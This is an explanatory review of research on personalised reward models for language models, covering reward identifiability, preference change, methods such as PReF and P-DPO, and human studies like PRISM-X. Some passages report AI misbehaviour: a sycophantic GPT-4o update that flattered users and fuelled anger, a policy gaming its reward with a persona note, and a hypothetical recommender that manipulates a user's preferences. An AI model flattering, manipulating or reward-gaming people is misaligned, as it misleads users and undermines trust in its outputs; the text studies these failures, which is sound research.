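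The difference in helpfulness probably made some pairs easier too, and differences in style may have as well. A simple classifier, trained on other pairs from the benchmark and given only how often each response used words such as "the" and "of", was right up to 65% of the time. But reward models do not seem to have relied much on wording, since paraphrasing every response changed the average accuracy of six of them by at most 2.1 points.

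Ma and colleagues call the model in the last row an oracle. It had the user's profile and the criteria that the preferred response was written to meet, so it is more like a verifier with an answer key. Nobody has such a key for a new question from a real user. The model's near-perfect score shows that a language model can apply a person's criteria once somebody has written them down, but the hard part is finding out what those criteria are.

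This supports the view that people have preferences that outsiders cannot query. It provides no evidence about whether those preferences are stable, because the benchmark has one question per user and one fixed set of criteria per question, and the users never rated the responses.

Ma and colleagues also gave the reward models up to ten of the user's earlier posts, which lowered the models' accuracy. A separate model trained to turn such posts into likely criteria made up for the loss and often raised accuracy above the original level. Past behaviour therefore contains some usable information, and several methods try to estimate a person's reward from it.

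The benchmark also provides evidence on whether a general reward model stays aligned with a user's wishes during training. Ma and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with PPO against each of six reward models, without a KL penalty. An AI judge that had the users' criteria scored the results. The untrained policy averaged 0.136. Four trained policies scored higher, up to 0.333, but the other two scored 0.093 and 0.077. The second-best policy came from a reward model whose accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 48.5% to 59.0%, so accuracy measured before training was again a poor guide to the policy's quality.

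Training a reward model on people's ratings of personalised answers has not produced a reliable judge either. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that such models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, about the same as strong AI judges. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how well any model could predict their ratings. They were also rating on behalf of other users, and the paper argues that users should ideally judge the answers meant for them.

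### Inferring a reward from what someone does

A trainer who cannot rely on outsiders might study the user's own choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much a learner could recover about a reward function from an unlimited number of such choices.

An inconsistent user's choices can reveal more than a consistent user's. If the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, their frequency shows how strong each preference is, while choices without mistakes show only the order of the preferences. Two users who always pick the shorter answer produce identical data, even if one barely notices length and the other strongly dislikes long answers.

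Suppose two users both prefer short answers, but one barely notices length and the other cares about it a great deal. If a short answer would have to leave out a useful warning, the first user would probably want the longer answer and the second might not, but a trainer couldn't tell the two apart from their earlier choices. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles would reveal the relative strength of preferences. A trainer could ask whether a user would prefer a medium answer for certain or an even chance of a short or a long one. People rarely face such questions about chatbot answers, though, and their replies might not be reliable. Strength can also be inferred from the mistakes people make when choosing, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the mistakes having exactly the assumed form.

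Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a more basic obstacle. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, with its biases, that a person uses to turn wishes into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. If a user keeps opening long answers and giving up halfway, they may want thorough answers but lack patience, or they may want short ones and keep misjudging the length. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely.

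Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but that does not work here. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants exactly what they do, whatever it is.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses the worst option.

A reasonable account of someone's goals and biases is more complicated than any of these. Reversing both the goals and the planner produces another account of about the same complexity. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof about planners, because the simplicity of an explanation depends on the language used to express it.

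Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about how people make mistakes, and that observation alone cannot supply them. The Bradley–Terry model, which treats mistakes as random, is one such assumption. People routinely make similar assumptions about one another and often agree on who is acting irrationally. It is therefore possible to estimate a person's wishes, but the estimate can be wrong in ways that more data on their behaviour would not reveal.

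Both papers assume that a true reward function exists. They explain why outsiders may fail to recover it but leave open whether real people have one.

### Is there one reward function per person?

The most direct test of a person's consistency would be to ask them the same question twice, but there is little data of this kind. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines three datasets used to study personalised preferences. Two of them, including PersonalLLM, use simulated users who are perfectly consistent by construction. The third contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, and the paper lists its consistency as unknown.

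Survey researchers aim for a reliability coefficient of 0.7 to 0.9, and Dong and colleagues think that human consistency in preference data probably does not exceed 0.9. They cite research showing that people answer less consistently when they have no strong view or when the options are nearly the same. Trained policies often produce responses that differ only slightly, so their users may well be less consistent than people answering a survey.

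In the summary data, the five most active annotators were split in 49% of comparisons, but each annotator still agreed with the majority between 81% and 87% of the time. Personalisation could improve on that only as far as each annotator is consistent, so it probably has less to offer for summaries than for questions of style or opinion.

Some apparent inconsistency may come from circumstances missing from the data. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, give the example of someone who asks for the most valuable films. The person might want an analysis of acting and camerawork at a film seminar, but box-office figures at a business event. These choices would appear contradictory if a reward model received only the question, but a model that also received the occasion could score both correctly. In such cases a stable reward function exists, but it depends on information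 missing from the model's input.

### Preferences that the system changes

No amount of context helps if the person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her preference is clear both times, but asking her again will not settle which one the assistant should follow.

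The assistant may also change a person's preferences itself. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want them, so the first one scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, which is more than the system can earn by leaving him alone. A system trained to maximise this total, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

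In this example, the reward matches Bob's preferences perfectly at every step because the policy has changed those preferences. In reward hacking, by contrast, the score diverges from what the person wants. Comparing scores with Bob's current opinion would reveal no error here.

Fixing the reward at the start causes a different problem, because the user's preferences may change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a personal reward model of a user called Charlie, who initially approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot learns to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because by then the chatbot may have reinforced the preferences that Charlie reports.

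Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. One uses the person's final judgement. They argue that ordinary RLHF for language models resembles this rule, because raters judge a response after reading it and a policy can earn more reward by persuading them. Another uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, which leaves no room for the system to help people develop better ones. The most cautious rule permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. Each of the eight rules either encouraged unwanted influence in some examples or ruled out too much.

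The examples are small and invented, so they do not show how often real assistants change what people want. But they establish that someone with complete access to a person's preferences at every moment would still have to choose which ones to serve. The mathematics does not settle that choice either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems welcome, such as a teacher giving a student a taste for a difficult subject. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

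### Written instructions and checkable rules

Since nobody can query all of a person's preferences, developers use signals that cover part of them. The simplest is a written description of what the user wants, which an AI judge uses to score responses. This covers only the wishes that the user is aware of, can put into words and thinks to mention. In Personalized RewardBench, models scored high when given the user's criteria, which suggests that a judge can apply such instructions well, but those criteria were specific to each question. With a general description of a person, the judge has to work out what it implies for a particular request.

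A policy can also exploit the description. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions for users described by a written persona. With an ordinary reward model, the policy learned to end its answers with a short note mentioning the persona's traits. The note raised the score sharply but did little to improve the answer.

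Zhu and colleagues replaced the reward model with one that writes a critique before scoring helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The policy revised its answers in response to the critiques and trained on both versions. Corrected for length, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter policy against GPT-4o rose from about 53% under ordinary PPO to 64%. The judge was GPT-4.1, which agreed fairly well with three human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71). The experts judged what would suit a described person, so their agreement does not show that the person would have been satisfied. Zhu and colleagues note that there is no single correct answer for a given question and user, which also rules out comparing responses with an answer key.

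Some instructions are precise enough for a program to check. If a user asks for fewer than 100 words or no bullet points, code can test any new response, and the test stays correct however long training lasts. The user then has a reward oracle for that one rule, like those used to train Tülu 3 to follow constraints.

A checkable rule, such as a length limit, covers very little of what the user wants. A length verifier gives the same reward to a clear 90-word answer and to a 90-word answer that leaves out the main point. It also enforces the limit even when the user would have made an exception. A developer can use such checks alongside a broader reward, but not in place of one.

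### The user's own past writing

Old emails and documents show how a person writes, and many users already have thousands of them. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (2024) tests this idea on emails by employees of the energy company Enron. A model receives details of an email, earlier context and a few points the sender wants to make, then writes the email in the sender's style. Human evaluators compare emails from different systems. The study's examples show typical faults of simpler approaches, such as invented facts after direct fine-tuning and generic formatting from a large model.

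A user's past writing is good evidence of their tone, vocabulary and habits, so it suits a model that drafts text in their name, but it is weak evidence of what they want to read. Someone who writes curt emails may want patient explanations from an assistant, and a doctor who writes in technical language may want plain language from a lawyer.

A person's old emails are examples of their writing and don't provide a score for new text. A trainer could reward similarity to an old email, as earlier systems rewarded similarity to reference texts using BLEU and ROUGE, but a new message has no original to compare with. Rewarding similarity would also reinforce habits the writer dislikes. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a trainer cannot identify those habits from the emails alone.

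### Clicks and thumbs-up

Ratings and clicks come directly from the user while they are using the system. They record whether a response pleased or interested the user at that moment. They cover only the responses the user saw, so training on them usually requires a model that predicts ratings or clicks for other responses.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that gave such signals more weight and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

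The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is only suggestive evidence about them.

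OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, which favoured the same agreeableness that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

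OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with clickbait, which wins the next click but lowers the user's trust. A system that optimizes only for the next step will always choose it. Optimizing over a longer period would correct that mistake, but it would also give the system time to gain reward by changing the user, as it did with Bob.

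OpenAI trained one model on ratings from many users, so this was also a case of pooling. Training a separate model on each person's ratings would remove the pooling but not the incentive to flatter. It could make flattery more effective, because the policy would learn what each person likes to hear. OpenAI's main remedies were to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user ratings are good.

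## Estimating one person's reward from a few answers

Instructions, old emails and ratings each capture part of what a person wants. A reward model that learns how tastes vary across many people is a more general substitute for the missing oracle. It uses a few answers from a new person to estimate that person's tastes.

Training a reward model on one person's answers alone requires too many answers. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a model trained this way needed more than 500 comparisons from a single user to reach full performance. The paper's own method, PReF, needs only 10 to 20 because it does most of its learning beforehand from other people's choices.

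### How PReF works

PReF treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y)

Each base function φ scores response y to prompt x on one quality, and each weight λ measures how much the user likes that quality. Suppose the base functions measure detail and warmth, and a user has weights of 0.8 for detail and −0.4 for warmth. If response A scores one unit higher than response B on both, the reward gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 60% chance that the user prefers A. If A is one unit more detailed but one unit less warm, the gap is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and the chance is 77%.

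The trainer learns the base functions from the choices of many users, so nobody has to specify them in advance. The choices go in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, approximates this table with a few weights for each user and a few scores for each pair. A small language model learns to produce those scores from the text, so it can also score new responses. Further training then adjusts the model and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

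Many sets of base functions fit the same choices equally well. For example, doubling every base score and halving every weight changes no prediction. PReF penalises large weights to fix the scale, but a learned base function still may not match a quality that people have a name for. In one dataset, GPT-4 could label the main directions of variation, for example as "Informal vs. Formal".

The table also requires several users to judge the same pairs, which few datasets offer. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore mostly used language models to simulate users. Their Attributes dataset has 84 simulated users, each of whom likes two traits, such as concise and humorous. They also used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with 1,500 participants. These participants did not judge the same responses, so for each pair a language model played 50 of them, working from their written profiles.

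For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only the weights are unknown. PReF chooses the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. It measures uncertainty as √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d lists the differences in base scores between the two responses, and H records what earlier questions covered:

H = βI + sum over earlier questions of p(1 − p)ddᵀ

Here p is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first response, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose β is 1 and the user has answered four questions in which the responses differed by one unit of detail and had equal warmth. If every p was close to 0.5, each question added about 0.25 to the entry for detail, raising it from 1 to about 2, while the entry for warmth stayed at 1. The uncertainty is then about 1/√2, or 0.71, for a one-unit difference in detail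 and 1 for a one-unit difference in warmth. PReF therefore generates two responses with equal detail but different warmth. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

After each answer, PReF refits the weights by logistic regression with the same penalty. If the user picks the colder of two responses that differ by one unit of warmth, the weight for warmth moves from 0 to about −0.4. Without the penalty, it would go to minus infinity, because a more negative weight always fits that single answer better.

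Finally, PReF can steer the output without changing the language model. It can use best-of-n with the personal reward or adjust token probabilities during generation to favour a higher reward.

### Results with simulated and real users

On the Attributes dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues report that their method, PReF, beat the original model's responses in 77% of comparisons after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. An earlier method, variational preference learning (VPL), compresses a user's answers into a vector that the reward model takes as an extra input. It reached 78% after 5 answers and 80% after both 10 and 20. On PRISM, PReF won 80.2% of comparisons after 10 answers, while prompting the model with the participants' own written instructions won 61.9%. AI judges playing the users decided these comparisons.

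The test with real people was smaller, with 28 volunteers. They were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each saw 30 prompts, each with two responses, and picked the better response or declared a tie. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the answers to learn the volunteer's weights. The other 15 pairs compared GPT-4o's default response with a revision of it, though the volunteers did not know these pairs were different. For each revision, the team had GPT-4o write many versions with random traits and selected the one with the highest personal reward.

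The personalised responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers preferred them almost always, while others were close to indifferent. The result is encouraging because the base functions came entirely from simulated users. But no volunteer saw a revision selected using someone else's weights, so part of the 67% could be because volunteers liked the revised text in general.

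### Reward features and the number of raters

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently proposed the same weighted sum and worked out how the number of raters affects it. They proved a bound on how far a reward model's average error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. Apart from a term that shrinks quickly as raters are added, the bound is proportional to

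√((W/n + B)/m)

where m is the number of raters and n the number of answers from each. W measures how much the error varies within one rater's answers, and B how much it varies between raters. More answers per rater reduce only the effect of W. If W and B are equal, 100 raters with 100 answers each give a bound about seven times as large as 10,000 raters with one answer each. A trainer with a fixed budget should therefore recruit as many raters as is practical.

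To test the method, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as length and number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each feature. With 10 answers from a new user, the method predicted about 70% of that user's other choices, averaged over 500 users. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same 10 answers in a prompt. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model didn't help either, so the base functions have to come from data that distinguishes raters.

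The simulated users' tastes were exact weighted sums, the form the method assumes. In a harder test, with existing reward models used in place of the simulated users, the method given 50 answers matched or beat the non-personal baseline in most cases.

### A learned embedding for each user

P-DPO drops the separate reward model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, gave each user an embedding, a short series of learned vectors that the policy reads before the prompt. In the basic version, it is the sum of a generic embedding, shared by everyone, and an offset for that user. Training adjusts the embeddings and the policy together with the loss

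loss = −α log σ(m_user) − (1 − α) log σ(m_generic)

Each m is the reward gap that DPO infers from the policy's probabilities:

m = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

The policy uses the user's embedding to compute m_user and the generic embedding to compute m_generic. Suppose a user makes an unusual choice, with m_user = 2 and m_generic = −1. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.72, of which 0.66 comes from the generic term. Reducing that term would make the choice more likely for everyone, but training on other users' data counteracts this, so the unusual taste ends up mainly in the user's own offset.

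For a new user, P-DPO uses the generic embedding and any written description of their preferences. The user's first few answers have no effect until somebody trains an embedding on them, whereas PReF can update its weights after every answer. Another version of P-DPO is closer to PReF because it builds each user's embedding as a weighted mix of 10 or 100 shared ones.

On PRISM, P-DPO's responses beat those of an ordinary DPO model, given the same written descriptions of the users, in 62% to 66% of comparisons. The test covered only 76 responses for 20 users, and the judge was GPT-4o playing the role of each user. The later PRISM-X study tested P-DPO on real people.

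### A written rubric for each user

A personal reward can also be a written judgement. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read some of a user's past choices, describe the user's likely preferences for the current request, write a weighted rubric and score each response against it. The model can infer that someone wants brief answers in one situation and expressive answers in another. A fixed set of weights can capture this difference only if the base functions take the situation into account.

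P-GenRM was trained first on examples written by OpenAI's o3, then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 point for scoring the user's chosen response above the rejected one, plus up to half a point if an AI judge found that the model's reasoning covered the user's stated preferences. To reduce noise, P-GenRM can write several rubrics for the same user and average the scores. It can also average in scores based on the preferences of similar users.

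The table shows how often 8-billion-parameter models predicted a user's choice on two sets of real conversations, filtered to favour cases where personal taste matters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary reward model, fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one rubric | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, eight scores based on similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
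| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics for the user and eight based on similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The ordinary reward model beat VPL and two other specialised methods in the study, even though it had no information about the user. With one rubric, P-GenRM beat the ordinary model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena, where each figure has a standard error of about two points, and by only two points on PRISM. Some of that lead may come from writing out reasoning before scoring, which can help even without personal information. Similar users' preferences were a useful supplement to the user's own, but a poor replacement for them.

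### Eight methods compared

Dong and colleagues ran eight algorithms on their three datasets with the same base model. Differences between methods reached 36% where users disagreed strongly, but were small for the Reddit summaries, where annotators mostly agreed. A separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline. Only a reward-model version of Li and colleagues' user embeddings beat it overall, by up to 6%.

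Separate models did well partly because they had plenty of data. The datasets contain 53,000 to 333,000 comparisons from only five to eight users, far more than an ordinary user would provide. Separate models also served unusual users best. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences, while the model with shared learning captured them only partly.

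Dong and colleagues tested ways to estimate a new user's reward from between 30 and 300 comparisons. Group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a small network on many users to generalise from a few examples, performed nearly as well as separate models trained on the full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model.

Other studies do not reproduce this ranking. Zhang and colleagues found GPO less accurate than an ordinary reward model on both of their datasets. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPO and VPL were right only about 50% of the time on PersonalLLM. Dong and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, but with much larger base models. A method's success with a few answers seems to depend heavily on the dataset and the base model.

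Fine-tuning a reward model on one person's choices can also reduce its general accuracy. When Dong and colleagues did this with an existing reward model, its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding agreed measures, such as safety and factuality, to the weighted sum as features. A developer could then fix those features' weights for every user.

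### Tastes that the base functions miss

A weighted sum can represent only tastes that its base functions can express. If two responses have equal scores for detail and warmth but only one includes a worked example, the reward gap is zero and the predicted chance that the user prefers either one is 50%, however much the user likes worked examples. More answers from that user will not change this. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that some of their volunteers may have been nearly indifferent because the base functions covered only a small set of traits.

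Adding base functions widens the range of tastes they can represent but leaves more weights to estimate. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, PReF gained little from having more than six base functions.

Tastes are also harder to learn when few people in the training data share them. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model with learned user embeddings on PersonalLLM. It predicted 89% of choices by users with common preferences but 70% by users with rare ones. On another dataset, VPL was right 77% of the time for majority styles but 31% for minority styles, so it usually predicted the opposite of what those users chose. PAFO trains a specialist model for each group and combines them into one, which raised the accuracy for rare preferences on PersonalLLM to 75% without lowering it for common ones.

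### Too few answers, or inconsistent ones

Ten answers leave a lot of uncertainty even about a single weight. A user whose weight for detail is 0.8 picks the more detailed of two responses 69% of the time when the two differ by one unit of detail. After 10 such questions, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.7, nearly as large as the weight. There is a 6% chance that the user will pick the less detailed response more often, which would give the estimate the wrong sign, and an 11% chance of an even split, which would make the estimate zero. PReF used six or eight base functions in its main experiments, so each user's few answers had to determine several weights.

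Users answer more consistently when the responses differ more, and better starting weights also help. PReF's penalty pulls every weight towards zero, as if a new user had no preferences. *Meta Reward Modeling*, the method in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), instead learns starting weights from earlier users, chosen so that they adapt to a new user with little training. Its tests on Reddit summaries allow 50 comparisons per new user.

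A personal reward model may also make little use of which options the user chose. Wang and colleagues tested models that take a user's past choices as part of their input. When they reversed every choice, so that the history described a person with the opposite tastes, 86% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the history, since including it greatly improved accuracy on the training data, but they may have relied on clues such as the topics of earlier questions. PReF cannot fail this way, because reversing every answer to the same questions reverses the sign of every fitted weight.

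Fitted weights can still make little difference to the output. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested PReF and similar methods on explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular reviewer. Each method picked one of 64 candidates, which the paper scored by its overlap with the reviewer's own text, measured by ROUGE-L. Typical scores were between 0.15 and 0.27, and giving each user another person's fitted weights changed the average by at most 0.0008.

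Ma and colleagues explain that the model had already read the user's profile when it wrote the candidates, so little personal variation remained among them. Their preference labels also came from ROUGE-L rather than from people choosing between texts. The result therefore does not show that personal weights are useless. The same swap would be a good addition to a test like PReF's because it would separate the effect of personal weights from the general appeal of the revisions.

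### Over-optimising a reward fitted to ten answers

Even an accurate weight can mislead if the policy moves far from the responses the user judged. Suppose a user's true reward for d extra units of detail is 0.8d − 0.1d², which peaks at four units and returns to zero at eight. A personal reward with a constant weight of 0.8 keeps rising and predicts a gain of 6.4 at eight units.

Answers about ordinary responses would hardly reveal the error. When one response has one more unit of detail than the other, the user has a 67% chance of picking it under the true reward and a 69% chance under the fitted reward. A trainer would need about 1,800 answers to that kind of question to tell the two rewards apart reliably. With 10 answers, the trainer can't realistically find the point where more detail becomes unwelcome.

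In an extreme example, Li and colleagues used P-DPO to train a policy on comparisons of Reddit post summaries by 10 simulated users. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For those three, the trained policy produced empty summaries, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as correct because an empty response is the best one for a user who always prefers shorter text. But a real person who always picked the shorter summary would almost certainly still want a summary.

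A KL penalty or a limited set of candidates keeps the policy closer to responses like those the user judged. PReF's human test limited the candidates to one-paragraph revisions of GPT-4o's default answer. Shenfeld and colleagues did not vary how strongly they selected for the reward, so the 67% win rate does not show how much further they could have pushed the reward before the volunteers liked the responses less.

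## Simulated users and how they compare with real people

Human tests of personalisation, such as PReF's with 28 volunteers, tend to be small because only the person concerned can grade the result. Researchers also can't measure how close a method came to a real person's true reward, because nobody knows what that reward is. Many studies therefore use simulated users, each a reward function or a language model that answers in place of one person. A simulated user can judge any number of responses, and if it is a reward function, the researcher also knows its preferences exactly. It plays the same role as a gold reward model in studies of over-optimisation, but a personalisation study needs many such oracles, and they have to differ from one another in the ways people do.

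### Users built from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, built a benchmark from 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. All eight answers are meant to be good, so people could reasonably disagree about which is best. Ten open reward models scored every answer. A simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores:

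R(x, y) = w₁RM₁(x, y) + w₂RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀RM₁₀(x, y)

The weights are never negative and add up to one. Users with different weights can prefer different answers. For example, suppose there are only three reward models, which give answer A scores of 2, 1 and 0 and answer B scores of 1, 3 and 2. A user with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 prefers A, by 1.6 to 1.5. A user with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 prefers B, by 2.0 to 1.2.

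Each user's weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how evenly the weight is spread. When α is very small, nearly every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models, but as α grows large, each user's weights become nearly equal across the models, so all users have nearly the same taste. Two random draws from a user's ten models, each made in proportion to the weights, pick the same model on average 92% of the time with α = 0.01, 70% with α = 0.05, 55% with α = 0.1 and 18% with α = 1. Zollo and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments.

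### Comparison with persona prompting

The more common way to simulate a user is persona prompting. A language model is given details about a person, such as their age, profession or ethnicity, and picks the response that this person would supposedly prefer. Zollo and colleagues compared the two approaches by having a population of each kind vote for the best of the eight answers. For the personas, they prompted one of their ten reward models with descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people.

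The personas mostly agreed with one another. One of the eight answers won a majority of their votes on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half for the weighted users. At least five of the answers were somebody's favourite on roughly 30% of prompts with personas and 60% with weighted users. The comparison may be unfair to persona prompting, because a reward model trained only to produce scores may make little use of a persona description.

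The weighted users disagreed more on prompts with words such as "imagine" or "poem" than on prompts that began with "who" or "when", which usually have a factual answer. This pattern is better evidence that they resemble real people than the amount of disagreement, because users who voted at random would disagree even more.

Zollo and colleagues compared the simulated users with real people on OpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions that Americans had answered, such as how worried they were about computer programs making hiring decisions. The score is one minus a measure of the distance between the simulated and human distributions of answers. The weighted users scored 0.839 for the US population, above every language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also came closest for 59 of 60 demographic groups.

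This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. For people with incomes below $30,000, the weighted users scored 0.838, while ada, a small, early OpenAI model, scored 0.833 and the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.693. A model probably scores well on this measure by spreading its answers widely, whether or not it has learned what people think. The measure also compares whole populations, so it cannot show that any simulated user resembles a real person.

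Zollo and colleagues do not claim their simulated users accurately represent human behaviour. They compare the benchmark with ImageNet, an image-recognition test that includes telling apart 120 breeds of dog. That task is unrealistic, but they argue it is hard enough for progress on it to carry over to real applications.

### Methods that share the benchmark's assumptions

That argument is weaker for a method that assumes the structure the benchmark was built with. PReF and the reward-features method both assume that a user's preferences are a weighted sum of base functions, and every PersonalLLM user is a weighted sum of ten reward models. If either method learned those ten models as its base functions, it could represent every user perfectly. Good results would then show that the method can estimate weights from a few answers, but not that real people's tastes are weighted sums.

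The construction also rules out some ordinary disagreements. If all ten reward models score answer A above answer B, every simulated user prefers A, whatever the value of α, because no weight is negative. A real person may still prefer B, perhaps because all ten reward models give higher scores to a thorough style that this person finds tiresome.

A higher score on the benchmark may not come from personalisation either. Zollo and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B-Instruct a few answers that a user liked before it responded to a new prompt. This raised the user's reward, but so did showing it the user's least favourite answers labelled as liked. Stronger models had written all the examples, so the small model probably gained by imitating better writing. A fair test of personalisation therefore needs a comparison with examples that carry no information about the user's taste.

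### Testing personalised models on the people themselves

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised models on the people whose ratings had trained them. The ratings came from PRISM, whose participants rated responses from 21 language models in 2023, giving about 46 ratings each. In September 2025, 530 of the 1,500 participants, born in 52 countries, returned for a new experiment.

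Each participant compared four models:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
- **Pooled:** the same model, fine-tuned with DPO on all the PRISM ratings together.
- **Individual:** the same model, fine-tuned on the same ratings with P-DPO, which also learns a short series of vectors for each user.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, given either the participant's demographic details alone or those details with a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o.

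The participants did not know which model was which, and the labels changed between conversations. They covered four topics: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. For each topic, they sent one opening message to all four models and chose the best reply. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

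The table shows the results. Odds, ratings and prices are relative to the generic model.

| Model | Best first reply | Odds of being ranked first | Rating | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The pooled model, fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, achieved three quarters of the individual model's gain in rating. In the full rankings, the individual model beat the pooled model in an estimated 51% of comparisons (95% confidence interval: 49% to 53%). Its lead in ratings was statistically significant, but only 1.5 points on a scale of 100.

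Even that lead is uncertain. Technical errors interrupted about 7% of conversations and affected the pooled model most often, so Kirk and colleagues corrected for them statistically. The lead shrank to 0.7 points when they instead dropped every topic session in which any model had failed, and to 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had encountered an error. The individual model's small advantage in first replies was more stable.

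No participant talked to a model using another participant's vectors, so the experiment cannot show whether the remaining advantage came from matching the model to the person or from some general difference between the two training methods.

Tailoring may have added little because people largely want the same things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model was already partly personalised. People tend to ask about their own interests, so a model that learns what suits each kind of question also learns something about the people who ask it. The age of the ratings is a less likely cause, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about ideal AI behaviour still held. Tailoring might help more with another method or with more than 46 ratings per person.

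The weak result for prompting applies mainly to small open models with simple prompts. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

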